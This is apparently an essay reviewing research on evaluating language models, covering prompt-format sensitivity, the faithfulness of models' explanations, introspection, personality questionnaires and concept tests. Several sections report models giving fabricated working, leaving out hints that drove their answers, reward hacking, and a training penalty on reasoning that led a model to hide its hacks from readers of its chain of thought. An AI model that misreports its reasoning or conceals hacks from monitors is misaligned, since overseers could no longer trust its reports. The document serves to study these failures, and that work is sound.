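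Scoring can also go wrong without the model writing anything. In many multiple-choice tests, the scoring program only checks which option the model gives the highest probability as the next piece of text. If a prompt would lead the model to begin with "The correct answer is", the probabilities for A, B, C and D at the start of its answer may have little to do with the letter it would eventually give.

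Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 versions of the prompt. They scored the answers with the usual automatic methods, then had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2, a fairly small model, scored from 25% to 90% under the usual method, with a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts. Under the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average rank correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the automatic scorer already accepted equivalent expressions, using the judge made hardly any difference.

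The original study contains some evidence for this view. For their main results, Sclar and colleagues scored the valid answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. When they instead checked whether the model's text began with the expected answer, the median spread rose from 7.5 points to between 12 and 28, depending on the model. Often the model had not given any valid answer. The scoring method could even reverse a result. On the task where colons lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 4.3%, they raised it from 33.2% to 61.2% under the other method.

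That is a strong reason to distrust the most extreme spreads. It is less clear how much of the typical spread was an artefact, because Hua and colleagues used newer models trained to follow instructions and tested 12 paraphrased prompts instead of searching for the best and worst ones. Their objection also doesn't apply to every result. An answer of 185 kiwis is wrong however it is graded, and survey questions have no correct answer for a grader to match against.

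Some sensitivity also remained after careful grading. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and for 73% of these questions the answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 prompts. The share was 86% on the school science questions but only 52% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. This fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's idea that models are most easily swayed when they are unsure.

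### Format sensitivity in newer models

Newer models seem less sensitive to format but are still affected by it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity falls as the models in a series get larger and is lower in chat models than in their base models. It also falls sharply when the prompt includes one solved example. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats the problem as well documented, but one of its most striking figures, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts, comes from Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model.

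Few studies seem to have directly measured format spread in the leading reasoning models. The closest recent evidence is a test by Kelly and colleagues at Google, in which leading models sometimes failed one version of a problem but solved the other three. Those versions differed in more than layout, so the result is probably better evidence about small changes of content than about format. GPT-6.2 Astra made so few errors that it can't have a large average spread on such problems, but it could still have one on harder tasks.

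*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) suggests that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples, but may still be affected by phrasing, the requested answer format and the available tools. The effect of harness settings on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is an extreme example.

### Averaging over formats

One remedy is to ask each question in several formats and average the results. This works well against a preference for certain letters. Zheng and colleagues rotate the options so that each one appears once under every letter, then average the probabilities:

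P(option) = (1/n) × the sum of P(letter attached to that option) over the n orders

Suppose a question has two options, Paris and Lyon, and Paris is correct. A model that favours the letter A might give Paris 80% when it is A but only 40% when it is B. Averaging over the two orders gives Paris 60% and Lyon 40%, so the model chooses Paris whichever order the user wrote. This takes n answers for a question with n options, instead of one. Zheng and colleagues also found a method that needs less computation. It estimates the model's preference for each letter from a small share of the questions and corrects for it in the rest.

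Averaging also makes comparisons between models fairer, because no model gains from a format that suits it. But most users ask a question once, in one format, and the average may be well above what they get. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report the whole range, though they accept that someone building a product can choose a format that works.

Even the range can hide large changes in which questions a model gets right. A model might get questions 1 to 50 right in one format and questions 51 to 100 right in another. It would score 50% both times, with a spread of zero, although every verdict had changed. Gemma-2's results on the school science questions are a much milder case. Its accuracy hardly varied between prompts, but 14% of the questions that people checked did not get a consistent verdict. For anyone relying on individual answers, the share of questions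 that a model gets right in every format is a more useful measure. If a model makes a mistake in every format, as it might with the five small kiwis, averaging across formats does not help.

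## Models explaining how they reached an answer

A user who wants to know why a model subtracted five small kiwis can ask it. A person who has just done a sum correctly can usually describe how they did it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can do the same.

Researchers asked a language model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Asked how it got that, it described adding the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carrying the 1 and adding the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers traced the model's internal activity and did not find this method, which is the one schools teach.

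### Two ways to add 36 and 59

The school method works through the columns from right to left:

6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1

3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95

The model used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer without any carrying.

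The model's account was partly right. It did use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, which it has memorised much as people do. But the account was wrong about the tens digit, which came from an estimate rather than from adding 3, 5 and the carried 1.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the paths by training a stand-in for parts of the model. It has 30 million "features", many of which become active for something a person can name, such as a sum that ends in 5. For a given prompt, the researchers can graph how the features affected each other on the way to the answer. The graph describes the stand-in, so they test it by changing the same features in the real model.

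In one test, the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of an academic journal. The journal's year is 1959 plus the volume number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that such features affect the last digit, even outside arithmetic exercises.

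The evidence that the model doesn't carry the 1 is weaker. The stand-in is an imperfect copy of the model, it doesn't explain how the model moves information from one token to another, and the published graphs leave out a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are some of those successes. The model could also compute the tens digit in another way that the method can't detect. Still, the two paths they found are enough to produce 95, and the model's explanation doesn't mention the estimate.

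Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model they studied learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its parameters until it produced correct sums, by whatever method worked. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, where people carry the one, so they don't have to match how the model adds.

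### Hints that explanations leave out

A wrong account of a correct sum does little harm, but it matters more when the real reason for an answer is a bad one. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the model had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. It then wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5, as if it had found the answer that way. When the researchers changed the user's number, the written working changed to match. When the problem was the square root of 64, which the model can compute, it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

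Tracing takes too much work to use on thousands of answers, so many studies plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. This design comes from Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt contained solved multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. Models were then more likely to choose the first option on a new question, but their explanations generally gave other reasons.

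*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether reasoning models mention the hints that influence their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Chen and colleagues also found that using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers made models' reasoning modestly more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. Reinforcement learning can also lead to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. When it made models rely more on hints to earn reward, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

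Young ran a similar test on 12 openly available reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the chain of thought as acknowledging reliance on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often.

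Young also scored the cases by searching for key phrases, and had a panel of three other models score the unclear cases. The table compares the two methods.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
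| A tag in the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Whether an explanation counts as faithful can depend on the definition of faithfulness. When a prompt hints that a professor favours C, a chain of thought might mention the hint, then argue for C on other grounds. A search for key phrases counts this as an acknowledgement, while a judge who asks whether the reasoning depends on the hint may not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for faithfulness in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. In some of the 10,276 cases, the hint probably didn't influence the answer, because even a trivial change to a prompt can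 change an answer.

Users often read only the final answer, which mentions hints far less often than the chain of thought does. Key phrases about the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks the models suppress the information. Another possible explanation is that the models were prompted to select exactly one option, and a short reply would leave out the hint along with everything else.

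*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found on standard benchmarks that models can also give unfaithful explanations when nobody has planted a hint. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to opposite questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

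### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers could try to fix the problem by training models on what their chains of thought contain, but an accident at Google shows how this can backfire. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning of a new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's safety work on the model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures on the accident.

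Google estimated the effect of a training penalty that could depend on the model's reasoning, using a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

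The 61% refers to the frequency of certain words. The share of hacks the model mentioned fell by less, from 88.8% to 63.6%, so someone who read all the reasoning would still have caught most of the hacks. But anyone who judged progress by how often the model wrote about hacking would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

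This result would have been fairly easy to predict from human behaviour. People who get into trouble for talking about shortcuts also learn to keep quiet about them, but may still take them.

### Models predicting their own behaviour

A model that leaves a hint out of its explanation may still have information about itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence. Unlike a model's ratings of its own personality, these predictions can be checked exactly by giving the model the prompt in question.

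The researchers asked, for example, what the second character of a model's reply to a certain prompt would be, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. They trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same large set of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted GPT-4o's (36.6%), so the result doesn't depend on one model being better at the task in general.

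In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to behave differently, but gave it no new examples of predictions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This makes it less likely that the model had memorised a description of itself.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates its reply internally and then reads off the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why models failed to predict things like the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a whole story is probably too long to simulate in a single pass through the network. It would also limit what we can conclude about explanations from the result, because a model could simulate its answer perfectly and have no information about what caused it.

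On the question closest to the hint experiments, the models were no better at predicting themselves than another model was. Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict when a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

Better evidence that models can sometimes report their reasons comes from an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). They trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision. The models then reported those weights accurately, and the experiment had strong controls against their working the weights out from the prompt. Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training rather than observed their decisions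 as they made them. Stored knowledge would still be enough for someone who only wants a true explanation, as long as it stays accurate.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when Song and colleagues had models judge whether sentences were grammatical, the models' judgements tracked their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-reports. Two models with similar training will often agree, so a model's report can match its own behaviour even if the model has no access to its internal states.

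### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers can check a self-report more directly if they create the internal state that the model has to report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by "concept injection". Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity when the prompt was about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that represents dust. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

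Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard versions of the Claude models never reported one. In the successful trials, the model reported the injection before it had written the injected word, so it could not have worked out the answer from its own text. In one of the odd failures, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", then added that the ocean remained calm.

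Under Lindsey's definition of introspection, a model's report on its internal state must be accurate, depend on that state by a route other than the model's own written output, and draw on an internal representation of the state. A model that has learned to describe itself as a language model, for instance, is accurate but has not examined its internal state. Lindsey didn't directly demonstrate that the models' reports drew on such a representation, and warns that models may have made up the other details in their replies, such as what the injection felt like.

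In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable answers, depending on where in the network the concept was injected, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. When it named a wrong one, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. Correct names tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

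Some of the positive reports may come from a general tendency to say yes. With one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and it sometimes agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims in the same setting, so a tendency to say yes can't be the whole explanation.

Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but injected nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injection. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. They may therefore be responding to anything irregular, rather than specifically to changes in their internal states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*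 (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection.

Models may also detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found internal signs of detection in open models that denied noticing an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2%, with no false alarms. In Firestone's terms, some of the earlier failures were probably failures of performance, not competence. But even a model that always detected an injected concept would still be far from able to explain why it answered 95.

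### People also misreport their reasons

So far, this section has compared models with people who know their own reasons, but psychologists have good evidence that people often don't. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

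This closely resembles what Turpin and colleagues found when the first option was always correct. In both cases, position influenced the choice, but the explanation gave a more respectable reason. Nisbett and Wilson also argued that people's accounts of what influenced them were generally no more accurate than outsiders' guesses, because both relied on the same common-sense theories of what affects a choice. Llama was likewise no better than GPT-4o at predicting when pressure would change Llama's answer.

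In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found an error they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, they secretly swapped the photographs and asked people why they had chosen the one they were now holding. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

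In an experiment somewhat like Johansson and Hall's, Lindsey placed the word "bread" in Claude's reply, where it made no sense, and Claude later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activity from before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Without the injection, Claude did better than Johansson and Hall's participants, but a stray "bread" is much more conspicuous than a swapped photograph of a similar face.

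Whether human behaviour mispredicts models here therefore depends on what we take human behaviour to be. The everyday belief that people know their own reasons leads to the wrong prediction, but it is wrong about people too. What people do when psychologists test them predicts the hint results quite well, since it leads us to expect a fluent, plausible explanation that leaves out the cue. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warned against comparing machines with an exaggerated picture of people, and those who complain that a model invents its reasons can easily make that mistake.

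I don't think Nisbett and Wilson's findings cover every case, because they studied what influenced people's judgements, not procedures people carry out step by step. A person who does 36 + 59 by carrying has to keep the 1 in mind while adding the tens, and can remember doing so. Someone who used a shortcut, such as adding 60 and subtracting 1, would probably report the shortcut. This is an assumption, since Lindsey and colleagues did not test people, but if it is right, the addition example is a real misprediction. The same goes for answers taken from a stolen answer key, because a person who used one might lie about it but would almost certainly know they had used it.

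### Why people and models get it wrong

People and models can give similar wrong explanations for different reasons. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people have little access to the processes behind many of their judgements, so they offer a plausible theory instead. They may also want to look sensible, or forget what happened. A model learns its explanations from text that people wrote, so it can reproduce human theories of human choices, including the mistaken ones. For example, "I carried the 1" describes well how many people add, and the phrase would appear very often in the model's training text.

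Training can also make a model's explanations less accurate. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model little reason to mention a hint, and the penalty in Google's training run discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts. People also face social pressure to give acceptable reasons, but developers can change what they reward, and they can inspect a model's internal activity in far more detail than anyone can inspect a brain. Evidence that a little training greatly improves injection detection suggests that at least some of the inaccuracy can be fixed.

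An explanation that sounds human has face validity, but that is weak evidence that it is accurate. When a person says they carried the one, they probably did, because the report normally comes from a memory of doing it. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same report but, as far as the tracing shows, hadn't carried anything. This is a failure of construct validity, because the report wasn't linked to the method the model used.

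### When written reasoning is informative

A chain of thought is more informative when the model could not have reached the answer without it, as with problems too long for a single pass through the network. If a model without a calculator multiplies two long numbers correctly, the partial products it writes are probably part of the calculation. The working it writes for 36 + 59 may not be, even if it comes before the answer, because the model can get 95 without writing anything.

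Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which models could often still reach the correct answer. Young notes that the effect varied widely between tasks. An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the model may not have needed the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as a careful person would. An answer that changes along with the reasoning is better evidence that the model was using that reasoning.

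The hint experiments test written reasoning where it is least likely to be informative. A model can use the hint that a professor believes the answer is C without any intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. Low rates of acknowledgement are therefore a poor guide to the reasoning behind a long proof or a day's programming. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even without mentioning the hint. That seems possible if the hint only prompted the model to look for an argument, and that argument then settled the answer. But a reader who wants to know about outside influence would still be missing something important.

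Even the steps a model needs to reach its answer can show how it carried out a plan without showing why it chose that plan. Young also cites research in which models encoded reasoning in text that human readers couldn't interpret.

Reading a chain of thought can still reveal a mistaken step or an openly stated plan to cheat, and Google's figures suggest that most reward hacks remained visible even after the penalty. But a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Removing the hint and rerunning the question several times is a better test than asking the model.

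## Personality questionnaires and concept tests given to models

People who misreport their reasons for one choice may still describe their general habits fairly well. Psychologists rely on this when they ask people to rate statements such as "I plan ahead and organize things" and predict their behaviour from a few minutes of answers. Exams similarly use a few questions to judge what a student can do across a whole subject. Researchers have given both kinds of test to language models.

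### How a questionnaire works for people

The HEXACO-60, a widely used personality questionnaire, has ten statements for each of six traits. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing with some statements indicates less of the trait, so the scorer reverses those ratings, turning a 5 into a 1.

Answers to questionnaire statements about the same trait tend to be correlated. Psychologists attribute this to an underlying factor. A questionnaire's factor structure is the pattern of which statements reflect which factors. Factor analysis is a statistical method for inferring, from the correlations between answers, the factors that could have produced them.

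The table gives invented correlations between four of the statements, after reverse scoring, for two groups. Two statements are about conscientiousness (planning ahead and, in reverse, ignoring small details), and two are about extraversion (preferring sociable jobs and, in reverse, rarely speaking up in meetings). Members of the first group differ from one another in the two traits, while members of the second differ only in how readily they agree with any statement.

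| Pair of answers | Group that differs in traits | Group that differs in readiness to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, notices details | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Prefers sociable jobs, speaks up | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Plans ahead, prefers sociable jobs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Notices details, speaks up | 0 | 0.5 |

Factor analysis would find factors in both groups' answers, but the first group's factors would reflect the content of the questions, while the second group's would reflect the direction of the wording. A scorer could still calculate a conscientiousness score for everyone in the second group, but it would not measure conscientiousness.

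Even in people, personality scores predict behaviour only modestly. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel observed that the scores rarely correlated above about 0.3 with behaviour in a particular situation. At 0.3, someone in the top half of scorers has about a 60% chance of being in the top half for the behaviour. Scores predict behaviour better when psychologists average it over many occasions.

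### Comparing a person's score with a model's

Two groups can share a factor structure and still have scores that aren't comparable. Psychologists often describe an answer like this:

answer = τ + λ × trait + noise

Here λ is how strongly the statement reflects the trait, and τ is the average answer at a trait level of zero. Suppose that λ is 0.8 for both people and a model, but τ is 1 for people and 2 for the model because its training favours agreeable answers. When both have a trait level of 2.5, people average 3 and the model averages 4.

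*Measurement invariance* means that a questionnaire works the same way in two groups, here people and models. At the first level, the same statements reflect the same factors in both groups. The second level also requires equal loadings (λ), and the third also requires equal intercepts (τ). Researchers need the third level before they compare average scores for people and models, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026). For ratings on a short scale, the third level usually requires instead that both groups move from one rating to the next at the same trait levels.

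### Looking for human traits in GPT's answers

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, tested whether models' answers have the same factor structure as people's. They gave the HEXACO-60 and a 42-statement questionnaire about four "dark" traits, such as sadistic cruelty, to 365 British adults and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Each model answered about 400 times at different settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words.

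The adults' HEXACO answers formed seven factors instead of six, but most statements still grouped with others about the same trait. GPT-4 Turbo answered some statements identically every time, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait questionnaire had too little in common for factor analysis. These two models' HEXACO answers formed mostly arbitrary factors, and each model's first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, much like the second group in the table. Lin cites a similar finding by Sühr and colleagues that models may agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts.

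Peereboom and colleagues could not test measurement invariance because they found no shared factor structure. Someone who looked only at average scores would still have concluded that all three models were more outgoing, agreeable and open than people, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more sadistic.

GPT-4 could have passed a common validity check even though its factors were arbitrary. People who score high on honesty and humility usually score low on dark traits, and among the British adults the correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were also negative, from −0.22 to −0.24. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were about +0.4, so its more honest and humble sets of answers also tended to be more sadistic.

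The study treats 400 runs of a model like 400 people. But a model may be more like one person answering the same questions 400 times, whose answers would differ mostly because of slips and changes of mood. There is no reason to expect those differences to group the way differences between people do. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that the correlations between traits should still have matched the human ones. That reply is weak, because a correlation across people need not hold within one person. The results are good evidence that these scores don't mean what human scores mean, but weaker evidence that the models have no stable tendencies.

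### Self-ratings and behaviour

A questionnaire could have an odd factor structure and still predict behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Personality Illusion* with the Big Five Inventory, which measures five broad traits, and a self-control questionnaire.

One study compared six small models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The training reduced the variability of the models' self-ratings by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-control. The traits also correlated with each other more as they do in people, so judging by the self-ratings alone, the trained models seemed to have personalities.

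The researchers then gave 12 trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology. A card game measured risk-taking, and word associations measured stereotyping. Factual questions tested whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy and stayed the same when they reviewed their answers. In a set of moral dilemmas, a user disagreed with the model's first answer to see whether it would give in.

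Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. Across all associations, significant or not, the smaller LLaMA and Qwen models matched the human direction 43% to 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%), GPT-4o (68%) and Qwen3-235B (82%) matched it more often, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly better than chance.

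These percentages may make the models look less like people than they are. Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times under different settings and looked for associations between self-rated traits and behaviour across those runs. Training had made the self-ratings more stable, which left less variation to associate with behaviour. They also took the direction of each association in humans from earlier studies rather than testing people on the same tasks. If a trait correlates 0.2 with a behaviour, a sample of 27 people will show the wrong direction about one time in six.

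A second experiment avoids part of this problem because the researchers deliberately created large differences in self-ratings. When they told models to be agreeable, self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but the models' readiness to give in to the user changed little and inconsistently. Telling models to be self-controlled also raised their self-ratings but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. A user who gives a chatbot a cautious persona and then checks it with a questionnaire would therefore learn whether the instruction had changed the chatbot's self-ratings, but little about whether it had changed its behaviour. Han and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and the higher figures for large models are a reason to repeat the work on newer ones.

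### A questionnaire that models passed

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *AI Psychometrics*. Their questionnaire had 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations, covering how useful they are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to buy from Amazon again. They compared 248 online survey respondents, all recent Amazon customers, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3.

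The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Li and colleagues found that changing the temperature hardly varied the models' answers, so they began each of 500 runs per model by giving a randomly chosen statement a random rating from 1 to 7. The model then rated the other statements one at a time, with all the earlier ratings in its context.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 gave consistent answers to questions about the same topic, while LLaMA-2 fell short on some measures. GPT-4o's answers were more consistent than people's. But the differences between runs came from a first rating that the researchers chose at random, so the test mainly shows that a model can continue a questionnaire consistently with its first answer. This ability reflects knowledge of how people answer, and the paper calls it "psychological reasoning", but it isn't evidence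 that GPT-4o has an attitude to shopping. Lin describes a theory on which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it cause changes in the score. Here the researchers changed the first answer, and no one showed that the model had an underlying attitude.

The paper's "predictive validity" is also narrower than Willner's. It means that ratings of usefulness and ease of use predicted ratings of intention to buy, so one part of the questionnaire predicted another. The table shows how strongly usefulness and ease of use were each linked to intention to buy.

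| Respondents | Link with usefulness | Link with ease of use | Variation in intention explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 | 44.3% |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 37.3% |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 19.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 18.4% |

Li and colleagues count the models' results as agreeing with people's because every link is positive and statistically significant. But for people, ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness, while for every model it mattered less than usefulness. A shop that surveyed these models instead of its customers could easily work on usefulness when its customers care more about ease of use.

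### Why a few exam questions are enough for people

Exams depend on a similar assumption about how a person's answers are related. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept only because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways.

Suppose that everyone has one of three ideas of what a haiku is: a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (the correct one), a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any poem with three lines. Two test poems are then enough to identify who has the correct idea. Someone with the second idea will wrongly reject a 5-7-5 poem, and someone with the third will wrongly accept a poem with three lines of four syllables, so only someone with the correct idea will judge both poems correctly.

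Suppose a model accepts 5-7-5 poems only if they are about nature. It judges both test poems correctly but will reject a good haiku about traffic. The exam fails because the people who wrote it never had to rule out this mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues write an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of examples for which

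if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it answers every question in a test of that concept correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly. The term refers to Potemkin villages, the sham villages to which Goodfellow and colleagues compared image classifiers.

The paper says that keystones are valid for models if models' possible interpretations are the same as people's. This condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam would also work if models made only some of the human mistakes, or made new ones that the exam happened to catch. These conditions are hard to check because nobody has a list of the mistakes models can make.

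### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins, cases where a model defines a concept correctly but fails to apply it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model had to define a concept, judge whether examples fitted it, produce an example that met a given constraint, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

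The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised the mismatch. For judging examples, the paper gives a failure rate of 0.55, but this is double the share of errors, scaled so that guessing scores 1. The models were wrong in about 27% of these judgments.

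It is much less clear that people would do better than models at applying concepts they can define. The paper gives examples of errors that someone who understood the concept would not make, but it reports no human scores. Many students can recite the definition of the sunk cost fallacy but miss it in a real story. Some of the test material came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and labelling the biases in those posts required expert behavioural scientists. If people who can define a concept also fail a quarter of such questions, a correct definition doesn't establish understanding in people either.

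To test the objection that a definition alone is too easy, Mancoridis and colleagues also required a model to judge several examples correctly before crediting it with the keystone. This helped only modestly. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then gave ten more correct answers in a row. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would do this only about 35% of the time.

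The paper also describes an automatic test that needs no human labels. A model that has answered a benchmark question correctly writes related questions, answers them and then grades its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers would be third cousins, but did not agree with this answer when grading it. The average reported rate across nine models was 0.62, which is again doubled, so the grading was wrong about 31% of the time. People also get confused about cousins, so a human comparison matters here too.

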